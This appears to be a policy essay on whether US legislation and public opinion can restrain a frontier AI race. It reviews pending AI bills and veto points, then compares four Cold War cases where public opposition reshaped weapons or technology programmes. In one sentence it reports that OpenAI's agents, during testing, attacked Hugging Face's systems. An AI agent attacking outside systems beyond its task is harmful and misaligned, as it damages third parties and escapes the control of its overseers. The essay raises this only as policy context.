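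Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* comes closest to ending the race. It defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could cover much of what the leading companies are trying to build. Individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make an international ban the aim of American policy, which matters if China would otherwise continue development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass.

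Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside users and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

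These bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. An AI law would need five approvals, as in the 17 percent example: from a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, 60 senators and the president. One determined opponent can matter more than the number of stages. If the first four each had a 90 percent chance of approving and the president only a 10 percent chance, the bill would become law less than 7 percent of the time.

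Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Other AI-related measures have support on that scale. McKie (2026) reports in *Federal legislative updates of interest to EBCI citizens (Nov. 10)* that senators voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up a bill that would speed up permits for energy projects and protect electricity customers from the costs of large data centres. The bill addresses voters' complaints about what they pay for electricity, and it may also make it easier to supply data centres with power.

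Trump would not necessarily veto every AI law. Hashim and colleagues say that the licensing in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how his administration already handles new models. Under a voluntary accord, the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. His record on binding rules is less encouraging. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

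Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. Trump would then be more likely to sign them. But the framework he described covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, so the law Trump would most readily sign might leave out catastrophic risk.

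Democrats are also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Lau and colleagues, citing the news site Semafor, report that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not stated his position.

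The committee chairs are behaving much as Allison and Halperin would expect agencies to behave. The chairs have a reasonable case against a new panel, which would have to learn the subject and, if it couldn't pass bills itself, would only add a stage to the process. But if each committee keeps its share of the subject, a comprehensive law has to pass through all of them.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on three speakers who disagreed about state laws at a Washington conference on 1 December. A Republican state legislator and a privacy advocate did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and an industry lobbyist doubted how comprehensive any law would be. But Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw real potential for deals in the next Congress.

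### Does inertia also prevent reckless decisions?

Alexander Hamilton defended the presidential veto in *Federalist No. 73* (1788) on the ground that stopping bad laws was worth the loss of a few good ones. A proposal that needs the approval of five bodies, each of which would approve it 70 percent of the time, fails 83 percent of the time, whether it is good or reckless. A president who wanted Congress to pay for a secret superintelligence project would have to get the money through the same committees that now delay safety rules. An AI safety law, once passed, would be just as hard for a later Congress to repeal.

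This defence works best when doing nothing leaves the world as it is. In 2004, the political scientist Jacob Hacker used "drift" to describe what happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. A law that was adequate for chatbots may be inadequate for agents that break into other companies' computers, even though nobody has voted to weaken it. In AI, veto points slow the rules but not the technology, so they prevent much less recklessness than Hamilton's argument suggests.

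### Expiry dates and mandatory reviews

An expiry date reverses the effect of veto points. If a weapons programme ended after five years unless five bodies each renewed it, and each did so 70 percent of the time, it would survive only 17 percent of the time. In practice, lawmakers often renew expiring measures routinely. The US Congress passed Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners' communications, with an expiry date in 2008, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite objections each time, although the debates led to some changes in the law.

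The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on whether it applies to the dangerous activity or to the restraint on it. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it, because its supporters had to win a new vote to renew it. Similarly, a final emergency order against a dangerous model under FRONTIER would generally last up to 90 days, though the government could renew it, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. This limit protects companies from a careless official, but it means the government has to keep making its case to maintain the restraint.

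Expiry dates can also endanger laws that few people oppose. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules. Roll Call (2026) reported that its long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency.

The June draft of the FRONTIER package would have overridden some state AI laws for three years unless Congress renewed the override. That is better than a permanent override, because Congress would have to reconsider it to keep it in place. But Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The problem with the SAFE AI Act is delay, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Fixed periods may be a poor way to decide when AI laws start or end, and a review that starts when a model reaches a certain ability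 would keep up better with the technology.

The mandatory review under the Nunn-McCurdy law can be too weak because, although cancellation is the default, the department that runs a programme decides whether to exempt it. Some programmes have been cancelled under it, including an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008. The Sentinel survived, though the review forced the Pentagon to publish a new cost and rethink the silos. The review would be a stronger check if an outside body had to confirm that no cheaper alternative existed, and if the Pentagon had to certify a programme again whenever its plan changed as much as the Sentinel's has.

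Congress solved a similar problem when it wanted to close military bases, which local members defended. From 1988 on, independent commissions drew up lists of bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole. Members could vote against the list to please their districts and still see it go through. Five rounds closed hundreds of sites. A commission on nuclear weapons or AI could work the same way, but its task would be harder. Almost everyone agreed that the country had too many bases, whereas there is no such agreement about how fast to develop AI.

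## When public opposition has changed weapons and technology policy

Public opposition has sometimes stopped or changed a dangerous programme, despite the agencies, contractors and veto points that protected it. Four well-documented Cold War disputes concerned open-air nuclear tests, a freeze on nuclear weapons, new missiles in Western Europe, and an American supersonic airliner. They differed in how many people objected and how strongly, whether people could see the harm, how much leaders disagreed, and what rival countries did.

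### The test ban of 1963

In the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. Parents could object to that without understanding nuclear strategy. In 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling and two colleagues drafted an appeal against testing, which 11,000 scientists signed, according to Common Dreams (2013), a progressive American news site. In November 1961, the organisers of Women Strike for Peace claimed that 50,000 women had joined protests across the United States.

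Most Americans did not yet agree with them. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that in July 1961, during a pause in testing by all three countries, a Gallup poll found two-to-one approval for American tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, the United States soon followed, and the Cuban Missile Crisis came the next year. By July 1963, 73 percent of Americans supported a test-ban agreement, though Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, stressed their caution. The poll was published a month after President Kennedy called for a ban in a major speech, so it isn't evidence that majority support pushed him to do so.

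Protesters had a more direct influence on the negotiations. Norman Cousins, a founder of the anti-testing group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped to write the speech. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, describes Cousins's role on History News Network and quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, as attributing the treaty to "persistent pressure" from movements and influential leaders. Seaborg's agency carried out the tests, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence.

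The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, but the military chiefs supported it only on condition that the United States carry out a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests because a ban on them seemed to require inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree how many. The United States went on to carry out about 700 more tests, over twice as many as before the treaty.

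An essay in The New York Review of Books called the result of the Partial Test Ban Treaty a "bonanza" for the military, which used underground tests to perfect missiles with several warheads. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* says that popular pressure against testing fell once fallout was no longer a major concern. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* reports that 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did by 1964. The treaty removed the harm people could see, but the arms race continued. Similarly, a company can satisfy a data centre's neighbours without making its AI safer.

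### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Other peace groups wanted the United States to stop alone, but Forsberg expected most Americans to support a halt that bound both sides. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982.

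That autumn, ten states voted on non-binding measures for a freeze, and nine approved them. About 18 million people voted, 60 percent of them in favor, according to Nukewatch, a disarmament group. In the polls, support among people with an opinion was 78 percent. The difference may partly reflect which places voted, and partly the Reagan administration's hard campaigning against the freeze. In experiments, official criticism lowered support for the nuclear ban treaty. *The SDI*, a study of the American anti-nuclear movement, describes an interdepartmental group that the White House set up to counter the freeze campaign. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed it.

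The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate refused to pass one. Three weeks after voting for the freeze, the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile with ten warheads, which suggests that members found it easier to support a freeze in principle than to refuse to pay for a weapon.

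Congress held up production money for the MX missile in December 1982. Cockburn and Ridgeway credited this to the freeze movement in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) and called it the first successful revolt against a major American weapons programme. Congress later limited the force to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. But many members of Congress and most of the military chiefs also doubted the plan for basing the missiles, so the movement was not the only cause.

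In 1984, the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the nuclear freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan, who won 59 percent of the vote. If 72 percent of voters still favoured a freeze, at least 31 percent of all voters both favoured it and voted for Reagan.

### Did the movement change Reagan?

Reagan had opposed every earlier nuclear arms control agreement, but in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Wittner credits much of this change to the freeze movement and its European counterparts. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election. In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained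 an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf argued that protest can push a government into arms talks by threatening its chances at the next election, strengthening its critics in Congress, or giving ideas to officials who already want to negotiate. Reagan opened talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982, at the height of the nuclear freeze campaign, and that timing is consistent with Knopf's argument.

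Other scholars emphasise causes outside the movement. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dated the change to January 1984 and attributed it largely to Reagan's fear of accidental war. Two months earlier, a NATO exercise called Able Archer had alarmed Soviet officials. Some historians point to Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, others to his military build-up. Mikhail Gorbachev is an obvious alternative explanation for the treaties, because they came after he took power in March 1985, by which time the freeze campaign was fading. Wittner replies that Gorbachev took ideas from Western peace activists, whom he met often.

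The evidence best supports the claim that the campaign influenced what Reagan said and when he began to negotiate. It is much weaker for Wittner's conclusion that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. He says both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by then, but the United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines.

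### Missiles in Western Europe

In December 1979, NATO decided to place 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. The plan was for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles (Congressional Research Service, 1983). NATO was responding to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could hit Western Europe but not the United States.

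According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, the decision weakened Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's support in West Germany, where opposition to it became a mass movement from late 1980. The CIA concluded that the West European peace movement had domestic roots, although Soviet efforts partly explained its rapid growth. In October 1983, several hundred thousand people protested in Bonn, and others formed a human chain more than 100 kilometres long. The West German parliament approved the missiles a month later, and the first arrived within days.

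Rattinger's *The Federal Republic of Germany* shows how hard it is to say what West Germans wanted. In May 1981, one polling institute described NATO's plan for both missiles and talks, and 53 percent approved while 20 percent disapproved. That same month, another institute asked how the West should proceed, and 67 percent chose talks without any new missiles. When a pollster asked what NATO's decision was, only 9 percent could describe it correctly. In June 1983, 79 percent opposed missiles in their own area. But two months later, when a question mentioned the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, 40 percent opposed deployment and 37 percent supported it.

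British opinion leaned against the missiles more consistently, though the wording again mattered. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* lists MORI polls in which 54 percent opposed the missiles in January 1983 and 51 percent did in late October, in response to the same question. In May, a month before the general election, 44 percent supported the missiles and 42 percent opposed them in response to a differently worded question.

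### Why the governments that deployed them were re-elected

Helmut Kohl, who supported the missiles, replaced Schmidt in 1982 and won the West German election of March 1983. Margaret Thatcher, who also supported them, won in Britain that June.

In Britain, the Labour Party opposed American cruise missiles but also wanted to give up the country's own nuclear weapons. Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons* reports a poll from later that year in which 73 percent opposed giving up British nuclear weapons while other countries kept theirs. People who opposed only the American missiles therefore had to accept a much less popular policy if they voted Labour to stop them. Flynn and Rattinger's *The Public and Atlantic Defense* finds that security issues strongly influenced British votes and contributed to Labour's defeat.

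Labour had other problems. *Public Opinion Background Note 146* (1983), a polling note in Thatcher's papers, put the Conservatives at 44 percent and Labour at about 31 percent in January, when MORI found a majority against cruise missiles. Britain had recently won the Falklands War, and a new centre party was splitting the opposition. In June, the Conservatives won a majority of 144 seats with 42 percent of the vote.

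The missiles seem to have mattered less to West German voters. Rattinger found that when people were asked in February 1982 about the country's most important problems, 54 percent of the answers concerned the economy and 9 percent concerned peace. Flynn and Rattinger judged that the missile issue had a marginal effect on the 1983 election result. Gassert gives it more weight in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, because Kohl had promised to carry out NATO's decision and resist pressure from protesters. Voters who objected to the missiles had a clear alternative in the Greens, who opposed them outright. The party entered parliament for the first time but won less than 6 percent of the vote.

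Deployment didn't end public opposition everywhere. Spencer (1984), in *West Europeans Still Predominantly Oppose INF Deployment*, reported on American government surveys in seven countries. By then the British narrowly approved of the missiles, according to his report *British Public Widely Supports NATO and Narrowly Approves INF Deployment*. In the Netherlands, Flynn and Rattinger found groups with a deep-seated rejection of nuclear weapons, and the government put off its decision until November 1985. The missiles meant for Dutch bases never arrived, because the superpowers agreed to abolish them first.

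### Did deployment make the 1987 treaty possible?

In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that this "zero option" came from the protesters' banners, according to Wittner's account on History News Network. The administration hoped to weaken the protests with an offer that many officials expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow refused, then left the talks when deployment began. In 1987, Gorbachev accepted a broader version, and the two sides destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

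Supporters of deploying NATO missiles in Europe argue that the Soviet Union had no reason to give up missiles it had already built until NATO had some to trade. The Heritage Foundation's *Missiles in Europe* argued in 1983 that deployment would help the negotiations. *1980s battle of euromissiles*, a later history page, says the missiles showed Western firmness and eventually brought the Soviets to disarmament talks. Breyman, in *Why Movements Matter*, argues instead that peace movements did more than the arms build-up to end the Cold War.

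The bargaining argument is plausible, because the treaty was a trade and NATO needed something to give up. But it doesn't explain why Soviet leaders walked out of the talks in 1983 and agreed to a treaty four years later. Gorbachev's arrival explains that better. He also made some concessions, including a pause in nuclear tests and a large troop cut, without getting equal ones in return, so he might have removed some of the SS-20s anyway. The protesters supplied the terms of the treaty but couldn't make either side accept them in 1981.

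Public opinion had a clearer effect in West Germany in 1987. Moscow insisted that the treaty also remove 72 old Pershing IA missiles that belonged to the West German armed forces and carried American warheads. Kohl refused in June but gave way in August, which Gassert attributes mainly to public opinion at home. In September 1983, 53 percent of West Germans told pollsters they feared threats from the East, but by September 1987, 63 percent saw no such threat. Kohl's party had also lost votes in state elections that spring, and his coalition partner favoured removal.

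He also wanted a planned visit by the East German leader to go ahead, and the missiles were nearly obsolete. By then the peace movement was drawing smaller crowds. Even so, the contrast with 1983 suggests that voters can restrain a government more easily once they no longer fear the rival.

### The airliner that Congress cancelled

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union on the Tu-144. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes how the American project survived technical setbacks and critical government reviews under three presidents. Congress ended it in 1971, after it had cost nearly $1 billion and public opposition had become widespread.

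An aircraft that flies faster than sound makes a loud boom along its path. In 1964, the US government tested public reactions by sending military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman considers the boom the key to the victory of those who opposed a supersonic airliner. He traces the opposition from Bo Lundberg, its central figure in the early 1960s, to a citizens' league led by the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff, and finally to a national coalition that lobbied Congress. Other opponents feared damage to the atmosphere or objected to subsidising an airliner.

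In March 1971, the House voted 215 to 204 to cut off money for the supersonic transport (SST), and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Time's *How the SST Died* recounts that President Nixon telephoned a wavering senator to plead for his vote. The House briefly reversed itself in May and approved funds, and Nixon praised it for defending jobs and technological leadership (The American Presidency Project, *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*). The Senate then rejected the project again by a wider margin, 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

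The opponents acted before many people depended on the programme. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* suggests that the supersonic airliner might have survived if the government had already spent more money and more jobs had been at stake. Still, according to HistoryLink, airlines had ordered 122 aircraft, and cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs. The programme also needed new money from Congress, so opponents could stop it by winning one vote in either house.

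America's rivals kept going. The Press (1971), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted a New York Times remark that the Russians could continue because they could ignore public opinion. But Britain and France, both democracies, continued too. Their voters were less concerned about the issue, and the two governments had signed a treaty that made it hard for either to leave. They ended up selling Concorde only to their own national airlines. The United States lost very little by coming second in that race, though Congress couldn't be sure of this in 1971.

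### What the four cases have in common

| | Test ban | Freeze | Missiles in Europe | Airliner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition | Active movement from 1957; about three in four Americans for a treaty by 1963 | 72% in polls, 60% in referendums, but few votes lost in 1984 | Huge protests; majorities that depended on the question | Persistent small groups, then widespread |
| Visible harm | Fallout in milk and teeth | None before a war | Missile bases, but no injury before a war | Sonic booms |
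| Divided leaders | President against many in the military | House against Senate and president | Governing parties against much of the opposition | Congress against president |
| The rival | Accepted the same limits | No joint freeze | Refused in 1981, agreed in 1987 | Carried on |
| Result | Tests moved underground | Softer language, earlier talks, probably fewer MX missiles | Deployment, then removal by treaty | Cancelled |

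The two quickest successes both involved visible harm. In both cases, the government could also meet the public's demands without leaving the country vulnerable to a rival. The test ban let weapons development continue through underground tests, and a foreign airliner posed no military threat. The freeze and the campaign against the missiles demanded much more, and neither succeeded while most leaders and many voters still feared the Soviet Union.

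The number of opponents seems to have mattered less than what they needed the government to do. Nearly three-quarters of the public supported the freeze, but only the president could negotiate one. The airliner's opponents had a simpler task, because Congress could end the programme by doing nothing. Leaders disagreed in all four cases, so their disagreement may help a movement but can't explain why only some succeeded.

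The four cases chosen here show that voters in a democracy can sometimes change the course of a technology race, but they can't establish a rule. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations. The cases are also well known because many people protested, so they leave out secret programmes that nobody had the chance to oppose.

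### Defence budgets and public opinion

Studies of defence spending avoid some of this difficulty, because they cover many years whether or not anyone protested. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people ask for more or less spending by comparing the budget they want with the one they have:

R = P* − P.

P* is the level the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for change. If people want to spend $280 billion and the government spends $250 billion, R is $30 billion and many of them will ask for more. If the budget then rises to $300 billion, R becomes −$20 billion and they will ask for cuts, even though their preferred budget hasn't changed.

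American opinion followed this pattern under Reagan. In 1980, more than half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence, but by 1982 fewer than a third did. Reagan's build-up raised defence spending by 40 percent in real terms over five years. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion*, compared how members of Congress voted on its first budget with what people in their districts wanted, and estimated that public demand had added almost $17 billion to that budget.

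Public opinion has affected military spending across years and countries. Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, found that changes in American opinion consistently affected changes in military spending. Eichenberg and Stoll (2003), in *Representing Defense*, studied the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden. In four of the five, public support was the most consistent influence on changes in the defence budget.

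This is good evidence of responsiveness but not of congruence. It also covers only total spending, and a government could cut its budget to please voters while still funding its most dangerous missile. Leaders also influence public opinion, especially about foreign threats, so some of the apparent responsiveness may be leaders following opinions they helped shape.

Hartley and Russett also found that Soviet military spending, and the gap between the two countries, mattered more than American opinion. American voters therefore had some control over the speed of the arms race, but less than the Soviet Union had. They did not always use it to slow the race, and in 1981 they helped speed it up. Voters have no comparable budget to react to with frontier AI, because private firms pay for most of the development.
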